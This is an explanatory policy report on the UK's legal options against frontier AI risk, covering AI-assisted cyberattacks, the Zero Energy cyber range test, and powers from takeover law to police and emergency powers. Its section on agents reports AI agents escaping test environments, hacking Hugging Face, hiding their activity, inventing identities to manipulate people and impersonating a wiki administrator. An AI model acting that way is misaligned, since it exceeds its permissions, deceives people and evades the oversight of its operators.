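# How a national government could intervene against frontier AI risk: Britain's options, from legislation to emergency powers

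## What threats would a government be responding to, and where could it step in?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and search a computer network for security holes. Companies increasingly run these models as AI agents, which carry out long tasks using digital tools with little human involvement. A few developers, most of them American, build the leading models, so most governments, including Britain's, depend on a technology whose makers they do not control. Several of the developers employ staff in London, but the most advanced models that Britons use come largely from abroad, and Parliament has passed no Act on frontier AI.

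The governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto pledged binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). By October 2026 the government had introduced no such law. Much of what ministers know about the danger comes from two expert government bodies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before and after their release, but it is not a regulator and has no statutory powers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the government's technical authority on cyber security.

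By the end of 2026, attackers were using AI to break into British networks, and AI agents had acted outside the limits their operators set. Loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot reliably stop or correct it, was still a forecast, but AISI had put that forecast to the Prime Minister in writing.

### AI-assisted cyber-attacks

In April 2026 two ministers wrote to business leaders about a change in who can mount a serious cyberattack (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). They said the worst attacks had long depended on a few highly skilled criminals, but new AI models were becoming able to do some of the expert work, such as finding weaknesses. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the NCSC's annual review, gives the narrower official judgement that AI will probably make attackers faster and more efficient but leave their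 goals much the same.

For most of the year, the evidence was more about software flaws than attacks. When the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, launched the annual review on 3 November, software companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). But on 24 November, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

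*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers connecting an AI model to a software framework that security professionals wrote to test their clients' defences. The framework then probes a target until it finds a way in. It searches exhaustively, learns at once from each failure and costs little to run. The model is often a cheap open one, or a commercial one accessed through an illegal reseller. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. But the NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, that the frameworks were noisy and so easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

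On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the Commons Liaison Committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He gave no totals, so the rise could be from a low base. The figure also counts reports rather than attacks, and organisations that had just heard the NCSC's warnings may have looked harder for signs of AI. Still, it fits what the agency had described six days earlier. The Department for Work and Pensions had itself suffered an attack the week before Burnham spoke. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators had not finished their work.

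Those attackers were mostly using modest models. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) showed more clearly what the strongest ones can do. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network on which AISI measures how well a model can attack. AISI spent five months building it with an American security firm, and the NCSC helped to review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path for the model to find, and its defences followed many of the practices that experts recommend.

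Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without login details for the systems it was to attack, and had to recover the stored, scrambled password of the main administrator account in the company's research division. The models were given only this objective (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. As recently as April, AISI reported the first success by any model on a small, weakly defended network.

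AISI attached a long list of qualifications, and some of them are large:

- It had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.
- The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond.
- A mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users, unlike those of most organisations.

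The test also left out things that might have produced stronger results, such as a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide. The price matters as much as the success rate, because an attacker paying $168 an attempt can afford to fail often.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate study on real software and hardware, supports the trend. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top tier. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber security if it can either produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second condition, while Irregular's result suggests that models may still be some way from meeting the first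 at its most demanding.

The NCSC responded to the December result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and urged organisations to review their risk assessments. The November attacks and the December test suggest different places for a government to intervene. Tighter control of the best closed models would have done little about criminals who run cheap open models against unpatched systems. Better patching would help against those criminals, but might not be enough against a model that can break into a hardened network on its own.

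### Agents that act outside their limits

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported incidents that began with a test and involved no criminal. In July, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped an internal test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Rough adds that the agents took steps to hide their activity. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes two more cases. During AISI's own security testing, agents invented human identities to try to manipulate people. In the other case, a group of OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on their tasks. From 26 May some of them edited the wiki under an administrator's name with one Latin letter swapped for a near-identical Cyrillic one.

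The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, gave Parliament the government's account on 7 September. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) describes a common pattern in which an operator set a task, usually with some rules, then left the agent to work alone for hours or days and choose its own approach. In one incident, an agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through an unintended channel. Some agents tried to get real people to do things for them, such as uploading malicious code.

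Narayan also gave reasons not to read too much into this. Every incident happened in an environment used to test or improve the models' capabilities. In some, the developers had deliberately reduced the safeguards, and AISI had intentionally left internet access on. Some environments were misconfigured, and some tasks could not be completed as instructed. Some models had been told they were in a simulation and continued to treat the real internet as part of it. Narayan thinks known security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented all the incidents. Moody makes a related objection, that the word "rogue" attributes a human character to software and hides the practical issues.

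These are good reasons to doubt that an ordinary business customer would see the same behaviour from the same model. They are less reassuring about the developers, because the precautions were known and some of the best-informed organisations in the field, including AISI, had not fully applied them. The outside organisations affected were not easy targets either. Narayan told Parliament that they had all met the cyber security standards of their jurisdictions. After its own incident, AISI stopped the relevant testing, investigated and published the results.

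It is also unclear how many such incidents a government would hear about. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for many months before the public did. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face break-in. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) asked, among other things, what reporting duties applied to such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

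### AI that helps to build AI

AISI warned about what might come next in a letter dated 29 November. Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee the next day, and the government then published it as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI found that developers already use AI in making their next models, and it saw evidence that this speeds up the work. It was less sure about the future. AISI wrote that it is "highly uncertain" how far the process will go, including whether AI could ever build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. While stating that it remained highly uncertain, AISI also judged that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

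AISI also told the Prime Minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham's public language was firmer than AISI's. In the announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, he spoke of a world "approaching a dangerous tipping point", whereas AISI had described a possibility and stressed how uncertain it was.

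If AI speeds up AI development, a government that takes the letter seriously has a timing problem, because the important events happen inside a developer's offices and data centres, before any product reaches the public or anyone is harmed.

### How a model reaches its users

A developer trains a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The resulting file of numbers is called the model weights, and anyone who has it and enough hardware can run the model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can copy them and run the model, and nobody can recall them.

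An agent also relies on ordinary software, which sends a task to the model, carries out the command it gets back (open this file, scan that server), returns the result and requests the next one, perhaps thousands of times. The software and the model can be in different countries. If the police seized a rented server in Manchester, they might stop the software but leave the model running in Virginia, and the same customer could reconnect from elsewhere.

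A state could in principle act at any point along this route, if its law allowed.

| Point | What a state could do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Require notice and safety tests; order a developer to pause | The developer, its staff or its machines must be within reach of the state's law |
| Weights | Set rules against theft; forbid publication or export | The power is worth little once copies are in circulation |
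| Data centre | Order the operator to cut off a customer or switch off machines | It reaches only machines in the country, and innocent customers may share them |
| Internet access | Order network companies to block a service | Users can route around a block or go through a reseller |
| Customer | Prosecute misuse; restrict use by public bodies; make likely victims improve their defences | Attackers may be abroad or unknown, and better defences take time |

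Early intervention can prevent more harm with a single order, since one set of weights may serve millions of users. But it has to rest on a prediction, which the developer will dispute. Once an attack is under way, the evidence is much better, but the state may have to pursue servers or accounts one by one.

### Four test cases

The four invented cases below allow each legal power to be tested against the same facts. All are possible with the technology of late 2026.

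- *The UK-hosted case.* A group rents servers in a British data centre and runs an agent on them, with a copy of the model on the same machines. The agent is breaking into hospital networks and disabling their systems. The company that owns the data centre is in Britain and can pull the plug. Officials have to find the right machines quickly, avoid cutting off other customers (who might include other hospitals), and allow for a second copy elsewhere. The warning in the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) was of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.
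- *The foreign-hosted case.* Criminals use a closed model, which its developer runs in a data centre abroad, to attack British companies. The developer could close their accounts within minutes, if it can tell which accounts are theirs. British ministers cannot touch the machines. If they block the service at the border, they also take it away from every lawful British user.
- *The open-weight case.* A foreign developer publishes the weights of a model that can do roughly what the Astra models did to Zero Energy. Users can strip out its safeguards. Within hours there are copies in dozens of countries, some of them on computers in Britain, and no company is in a position to withdraw it.
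- *The pre-release case.* A developer with staff in London has trained a model and not yet released it. Independent testers think it unsafe; the company disagrees and means to go ahead. The weights may be on servers in another country. Nobody has been hurt.

The last case is close to real events. Constantin reports that AISI spent four days in mid-November testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and later that month OpenAI launched the model, which it had itself rated "Critical". British officials can therefore learn what a model can do before it is released, but AISI's access gives ministers no power to hold it back.

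### Acts, regulations, directions and the prerogative

What ministers can lawfully do in each case depends on the kind of power they hold. An Act is law passed by Parliament. It can create crimes, set up a regulator or give ministers powers, and the courts cannot strike it down. Regulations are more detailed law that ministers make under a power given by an Act, and they must stay within that power. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, for example, lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content; Rough found that they had not done so by October 2026. A direction is a legally binding order from a minister or regulator to a named person or company. It can be very quick if an Act already allows it. The prerogative is the set of powers that ministers hold from the Crown rather than from an Act, such as defence of the realm. Ministers can often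 use it without a vote in Parliament, but they cannot use it to create a new crime or override an Act. Anyone affected by regulations, a direction or a use of the prerogative can generally ask for judicial review, in which a court can quash the decision if the public body acted unlawfully.

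## What can British ministers already order under existing law?

Apart from the unused AI clause in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, ministers have no powers written specifically for AI models. An order against a developer or a data centre would have to rely on laws on company takeovers, phone networks, electricity or crime. Some of these powers are very broad and carry heavy penalties, but ministers can usually use them only after a particular event or only against one kind of company.

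### Orders about takeovers and assets

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine and control deals that could endanger national security. According to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026), the Minister for the Cabinet Office makes these decisions, and Louise Haigh has held that post since 20 July 2026.

These powers depend on a "trigger event", in which someone gains control of a company or an asset. For a company, that means acquiring a shareholding or voting share that crosses 25%, 50% or 75%, or a smaller stake that gives the buyer material influence over the company's policy. For an asset, it means acquiring a right that lets the holder use it or direct how others use it. Assets include software, source code and algorithms, so model weights almost certainly count. Weights on a foreign server also count if someone uses them in connection with activities in Britain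 or to supply customers there.

A minister can "call in" such a deal if they reasonably suspect that it has happened or is being planned, and that it may put national security at risk. The assessment lasts 30 working days, and the minister can add another 45. During that time, the minister can make an interim order to stop the parties from doing anything that would undermine the review. To make a final order, the minister must be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that the deal creates a risk, and must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. The order can require people to do or stop doing particular things, or appoint someone to supervise their activities. It can cover conduct abroad by anyone who carries on business in Britain. Disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Instead of prosecution, the minister can fine a business up to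 £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Ministers use the Act regularly but sparingly. In the year to March 2026 they called in 60 deals, cleared 44 and made nine final orders, according to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026). They had made 17 final orders the year before, and only one of the nine latest orders blocked a deal outright, according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026). The UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), which officials keep up to date, shows how broad the term "acquisition" can be. One order concerned know-how for a vision-sensing chip. Another concerned a large battery that a company gained control of when the energy regulator granted the company a licence.

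Proposed reforms would narrow the list of AI deals that companies must notify in advance and widen the list for data centres, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). Ministers can call in a deal whether or not anyone had to notify it, so the reforms would affect which deals they hear about more than their power to intervene. A more basic limit is that the risk must come from the deal, so ministers cannot use this power against a company that trains a dangerous model with its own staff and money.

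### National security notices

Section 252 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 comes closer to an emergency power. It lets a Secretary of State give a telecommunications operator in the UK a notice requiring it to take whatever steps the minister considers necessary in the interests of national security. The steps must be proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge who oversees surveillance powers, must approve the decision before the minister gives the notice.

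One purpose listed in the section is dealing with an emergency, which includes an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare somewhere in the UK. An attack that disabled hospitals would clearly qualify. Anything the notice requires the operator to do is lawful for all purposes, so a customer who lost service could not sue the operator for complying.

Much then depends on who counts as a telecommunications operator. The UK government's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) defines the term to include cloud-based services that store or manage communications, but apps and websites only so far as they provide a telecommunications service. A cloud company that rents out servers and connects them to the internet probably qualifies, but it is doubtful whether a landlord that supplies only floor space, cooling and electricity does.

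The code lists some typical uses of a notice: sending the intelligence services' communications by a safer route, keeping a pool of trusted staff, or refraining from something the operator would otherwise do. None of these is close to switching off a customer's machines, but they are only examples. A notice's main purpose also cannot be something that needs a surveillance warrant, such as interception, though an operator probably does not need one to disconnect its own server.

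The procedure takes time because section 255 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the minister to consult the operator first and consider the cost, the technical feasibility and the likely number of users. As Parliament originally passed the Act, an operator could also refer a notice back to the minister and did not have to comply with the disputed part until the minister had reviewed it. An operator that refuses to comply faces no fine. The minister has to ask a court for an injunction, and the operator would risk punishment for contempt only if it defied the injunction. A notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it or adds to its requirements.

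Ministers use these notices, but almost nothing about them is public because an operator must not reveal that it has received one. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner recorded approvals in the annual report for 2019 and cited access to a particular facility as an example of what a notice could require. According to the UK government's *National security notices code of practice* (2018), section 252 partly replaced a power in the Telecommunications Act 1984 that ministers had used for civil emergencies, among other things. No notice about AI is publicly known, but given the secrecy, this is weak evidence that none exists.

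### Designated vendor directions and the removal of Huawei

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave ministers control over whose products British phone and internet networks use. A minister can designate a supplier if national security requires it, then direct a public communications provider, such as BT or Vodafone, to restrict, remove, disable or modify that supplier's goods and services. The direction must also be necessary for national security, and it must be proportionate. A provider that disobeys risks a penalty of up to 10% of its relevant turnover, or £100,000 a day if it continues to disobey.

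For example, the government announced in July 2020 that equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei would leave Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027, but it could not compel anyone until Parliament passed the Act in November 2021. Officials then consulted Huawei and 35 providers from 18 February to 21 March 2022, according to the UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022). The government issued the legal orders on 13 October 2022, and its announcement, *Huawei legal notices issued*, described them as putting its earlier position on a legal footing.

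The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* contains 12 requirements. Some took effect the day after it was issued, including a ban on installing new Huawei equipment in 5G networks except to maintain existing equipment. Others gave operators time to adjust. After July 2023, Huawei equipment could serve no more than 35% of each type of 5G base station site, and operators had to remove it from the networks' core functions by the end of December 2023. The last deadline, for removing it from 5G altogether, is 31 December 2027.

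The minister was concerned partly that Chinese law can oblige companies to assist the state, and partly about Huawei's products. British experts had found poor engineering in them, and American sanctions had forced Huawei to use parts that nobody in Britain could properly check. Huawei disputed all of this. It argued that other suppliers carried similar risks, so rules for the whole industry would be fairer, and that removing one supplier would make Britain more dependent on the rest. The UK government rejected those arguments but narrowed the ban to exclude antennas with very little active electronics, and the NCSC agreed to help providers identify equipment affected by the sanctions. The minister later told Ofcom, the communications regulator, to check compliance, in the *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003*.

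A minister could use the same route against an AI developer. The grounds for designation include the quality and security of a product, so the developer need not be Chinese or under hostile control. Phone companies that used its model to run their networks could have to remove it. But the power covers only those networks, so it would not stop a bank or a hospital from using the same model, or a phone company's customers from reaching it over the internet. Removal could also be slow if the networks had come to depend on the model. After deciding in 2020 to remove one supplier's equipment, the government allowed more than seven years for the work.

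### Cyber security regulators

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 cover organisations that an attacker might target, including essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and the larger cloud services, online marketplaces and search engines. Each organisation must take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect the systems it relies on and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Sector regulators enforce the rules, and in some sectors the regulator is a minister. Regulators can inspect an organisation, order it to correct a failing and fine it up to £17 million in the worst cases. They have relied much more on inspection and advice than on fines.

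These orders concern an organisation's own security. A regulator could make a hospital trust repair a badly protected network, which would help against the attacks that the NCSC described in November, but it could not make a cloud company stop hosting a model on the grounds that the model was dangerous to other people. The 2018 Regulations do not cover data centres as such, though the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add them.

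### Could ministers cut off a data centre's electricity?

Data centres need enormous amounts of power, so cutting off their electricity looks like an obvious way to shut them down. The Energy Secretary holds the relevant powers under two Acts.

The Energy Act 1976 lets ministers make orders regulating or prohibiting the supply or use of electricity and fuel. In ordinary times, the purpose of these orders is to conserve energy, and one long-standing order limits the heating of most workplaces. Ministers can obtain stronger powers, including the power to direct energy suppliers, if an actual or threatened emergency affects fuel or electricity supplies. The government activated these powers in September 2000, when protesters blockaded oil refineries and petrol stations ran out of fuel. Breaking an order under the Act is a criminal offence.

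Under section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989, the minister can direct a licensed electricity company to do, or not do, a particular thing. The direction must serve to protect the electricity system's buildings and installations, or to reduce the effects of a civil emergency, which the Act defines as one that is or may be likely to disrupt electricity supplies. The company must by law comply, and the minister can keep the direction secret on national security grounds. The power appears to permit an order to disconnect a single building, but only for one of those two purposes.

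The lawfulness of a disconnection therefore depends on what the AI system is attacking. If an agent in a British data centre were trying to bring down the grid, a section 96 direction to disconnect the building would be defensible, because it would protect the electricity system. If the same agent were attacking hospitals, the Act would not cover the disconnection, however urgent the case. Courts expect ministers to use a power for the purpose Parliament intended, and a claim that the government was saving electricity would look like a pretext. Ministers are not publicly known to have used either Act to single out a data centre.

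Disconnecting a data centre from the grid might not work quickly, because batteries and diesel generators can often keep it running for a day or longer. When the backup power ran out, every other customer in the building would lose service too.

### Police powers

The police can act against the machines more directly, but ministers cannot order them to do so. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, knowingly gaining unauthorised access to a computer carries up to two years in prison. Deliberately or recklessly impairing a computer without authority carries up to ten years. An attack that endangers lives or national security can bring a life sentence.

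In England and Wales, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allows a magistrate to grant a search warrant if there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed a serious enough offence, such as computer misuse, and that the premises hold important evidence. If a company holds its customers' data in confidence, as a data centre operator normally would, the police may have to go to a circuit judge instead. Once inside, officers can seize a machine to stop anyone altering or destroying the evidence on it. They can also enter without a warrant to save life or limb, which an attack on a hospital's systems might justify.

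These everyday powers can work on a large scale. In February 2024 the National Crime Agency and its foreign partners took over the systems of LockBit, a ransomware gang, and brought down 34 servers in eight countries, including Britain. But that operation followed a long investigation, and a government facing a live attack would not have months to prepare.

Investigators can also seek to suspend an attacker's internet addresses. Nominet, which runs the .uk registry, voluntarily suspends domain names when the police report criminal use. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 provides for court orders that suspend a domain name or IP address used for serious crime. Suspension can cut attackers off from a server, but an AI agent with its own copy of the model might keep working if its machine had another connection.

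### The prerogative

When no Act fits, the Crown's old prerogative power to defend the realm may not fill the gap, because where a statute already deals with the subject, ministers have to use it and accept its conditions. The leading case is *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel*, which the House of Lords decided in 1920. During the First World War the army took over a London hotel for its air staff, and the government argued that the prerogative let it do so without paying the compensation that the owners claimed as a legal right. The Lords disagreed because Parliament had already legislated on taking property for defence and had made compensation a condition.

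Under this rule, ministers could not use the prerogative to issue what amounted to a national security notice without the Judicial Commissioner. Nor could they use it to avoid the limits in the electricity Acts or the safeguards on emergency regulations. Government lawyers would have one helpful precedent, a 1987 Court of Appeal ruling that the Home Secretary could supply a police force with plastic bullets and CS gas to keep the peace, even though an Act already dealt with police equipment. But supplying the police is very different from ordering a private company to shut down its computers.

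The prerogative is stronger in war. The courts have accepted that the Crown may destroy private property to keep it from an advancing enemy, as British forces did to oil installations in Burma in 1942. Ministers might have a case for using this power if a hostile state were using a British data centre as part of an armed attack. They would not have one against a criminal gang renting a server, because that is not a war.

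### The UK-hosted and pre-release cases

| Power | What must come first | Sanction | Used? | UK-hosted case | Pre-release case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security and Investment Act orders | Someone gains control of a company or asset | Up to five years in prison, or a fine of up to £10 million or 5% of turnover | Nine final orders in 2025–26 | Arguable, but awkward and untried | Only through a deal |
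| National security notice | Judicial Commissioner's approval; a UK telecoms operator | Injunction | Yes, in secret | Best ministerial route, if the host qualifies | A very stretched argument |
| Designated vendor direction | Designation of the supplier | Up to 10% of turnover | Huawei, 2022 | No use | Keeps the model out of phone networks |
| 2018 Regulations | A failure in an organisation's own security | Up to £17 million | Mostly inspection and advice | Strengthens the victims | No use |
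| Electricity powers | A need to save energy, or a threat to supply | Criminal offence (1976 Act); duty to comply (1989 Act) | Fuel protests, 2000 | Only if the attack threatens supply | No use |
| Police powers | A suspected crime, or danger to life | Arrest and prosecution | Routinely | Strongest route | No crime yet |
| Prerogative | No statute covering the ground | None of its own | In wartime | Not short of war | No use |

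In the UK-hosted case, officials would probably phone the hosting company first. Hosting companies' terms normally forbid hacking, so a company that believed the officials could disconnect the group at once without any order. If the company refused, doubted the evidence or feared being sued, the police could seize the machines. A national security notice could also require the company to disconnect them, and could protect it from claims. A minister can also issue a warrant under the Intelligence Services Act 1994 for the intelligence agencies to interfere with property.

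Even the National Security and Investment Act applies on a literal reading, because renting a server gives the group a right to use an asset. But the minister has to give the call-in notice to whoever acquired the asset, in this case an unidentified criminal, so it would be strange to rely on the Act while hospitals were losing their systems.

Existing powers cover the UK-hosted case fairly well, mainly because there is an obvious crime and a company within reach. They are harder to use if nobody meant any harm. If one of the agents that escaped from tests in the summer had been running in a British data centre, its operator might have committed no offence, because the main computer misuse crimes require a person to know that the access or act is unauthorised. Without a suspected crime, the police could not get an ordinary search warrant and would have to show a danger to life. A national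 security notice doesn't require a crime, but it can only be given to a telecoms operator, and the building's owner might not be one. None of these powers requires a data centre to make sure in advance that it can find and isolate one customer's machines within minutes.

Existing law covers the pre-release case much less well. If an investor were about to buy a large stake in the developer, or a cloud company were about to receive a copy of the weights, ministers could call in that deal and impose conditions. But the conditions would have to address a risk that the deal itself created, so ministers would find it difficult to justify blocking the model's release because the developer was gaining a new shareholder.

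A more ambitious argument is that a model launch consists of thousands of small acquisitions, because every business customer who signs up acquires a right to use software. The Act's wording leaves room for this, but each customer would be a separate acquirer, and Parliament designed the Act to screen investments, not to license products. Another possible argument is that a developer with a London office and a chat service is a telecommunications operator, so ministers could use a national security notice to order it to hold back a release. A Judicial Commissioner would have to accept that reading first, and the notice would be enforceable only against someone in the UK.

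The criminal law offers a weak deterrent. Under the Computer Misuse Act, it is an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used for hacking, with a maximum sentence of two years. A developer that had read alarming test results might worry about prosecution, but prosecutors would have to prove what its staff actually believed, and its lawyers would argue that the model has millions of lawful uses and that the company trusts its safeguards. The offence is committed only when someone supplies or offers the program, so ministers cannot use it to order a delay while the testers and the company argue about the results.

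## What would a law on frontier AI developers require?

A new Act could put duties on developers while they are training a model, so ministers would not have to wait for a takeover or a crime before acting. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, the Labour government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. This was already more tentative than its manifesto's pledge of binding regulation, as Jones (2026) notes in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*.

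Ministers never published a draft bill, so its likely contents can only be inferred from speeches and press reports. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said the bill would turn AI companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that one proposed measure would require companies to hand over large models to AISI for testing. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 included bills on cyber security, health data and digital identity, but no AI bill.

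### What AISI can see without a law

AISI relies on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the leading companies agreed to pre-release testing, but reports soon followed that some had not given access. According to Computer Weekly, a parliamentary committee responded that this would undermine the institute's work if true, and asked ministers which models AISI had been unable to obtain and why.

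Access seems to have improved since then. In May 2026 a minister told MPs that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies, including Anthropic over its Mythos model, before they deployed their models, according to a transcript published by Westminster Brief. But "engaged" could mean anything from a meeting to weeks of testing.

A foreign government can also interrupt the arrangement. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, then reversed that decision, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A British Act could not have overruled the US government, but it would have let the companies cite a legal duty in reply instead of only a promise.

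### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, gives the fullest official account of what a law might contain. The committee, made up of Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

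The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework:

1. There is no definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. The state has no statutory right of access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify a developer's safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and use inside the company are too weak.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
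6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government lacks the power to restrict or halt a deployment.
8. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights.
9. People harmed by AI have inadequate routes to compensation.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee thought closing these gaps might require five approaches at once: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The first two would affect developers most directly. A targeted rule might require a company to report a break-in within 72 hours, so the company and the regulator would both know whether it had complied. A general duty would resemble Britain's workplace safety law, which requires employers to protect their staff so far as is reasonably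 practicable. The duty on developers could cover a danger that nobody foresaw when Parliament created it, but a company might not learn that it had done too little until a regulator or court said so.

The first gap matters in the pre-release case because the testers and the company might agree on everything the model can do and still disagree about whether the risk is tolerable. At present the company's own threshold decides, and even that may not prevent a launch. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a "Critical" rating. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. An Act could give a "Critical" rating legal consequences, such as a compulsory outside review.

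### Laws that other governments have passed

Several of these duties are already in US state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. New York's legislature first passed a stronger version, which banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $1 million. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

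The European Union's AI Act goes further. Its duties on providers of general-purpose models, which include frontier models, began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The heaviest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU.

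| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
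| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | No annual audit, but the Commission can order an evaluation |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Can officials stop a release? | No | No | They can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The thresholds rely on rough measures of danger. California counts a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it, ten times the EU's figure. The amount of computation used in training is easy to measure and usually rises with ability, but it is a poor guide to what a particular model can do. The revenue test exempts small firms from the paperwork, though a small firm could still build something dangerous.

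The fines differ even more. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets California's revenue test, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. A fine on this scale is unlikely to outweigh the profit from an early launch, but the European maximum might for a company with billions in sales.

### How the Commission's powers work

The Commission acts through its AI Office. Under Article 91 of the Act, the office can demand documents and information about a model. If the answers are insufficient, or the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can require access to the model, including its source code, but must state its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

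The last step is Article 93, under which the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request can be fined. The Commission can also negotiate first and make the provider's own promises binding. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often offer changes to end an investigation.

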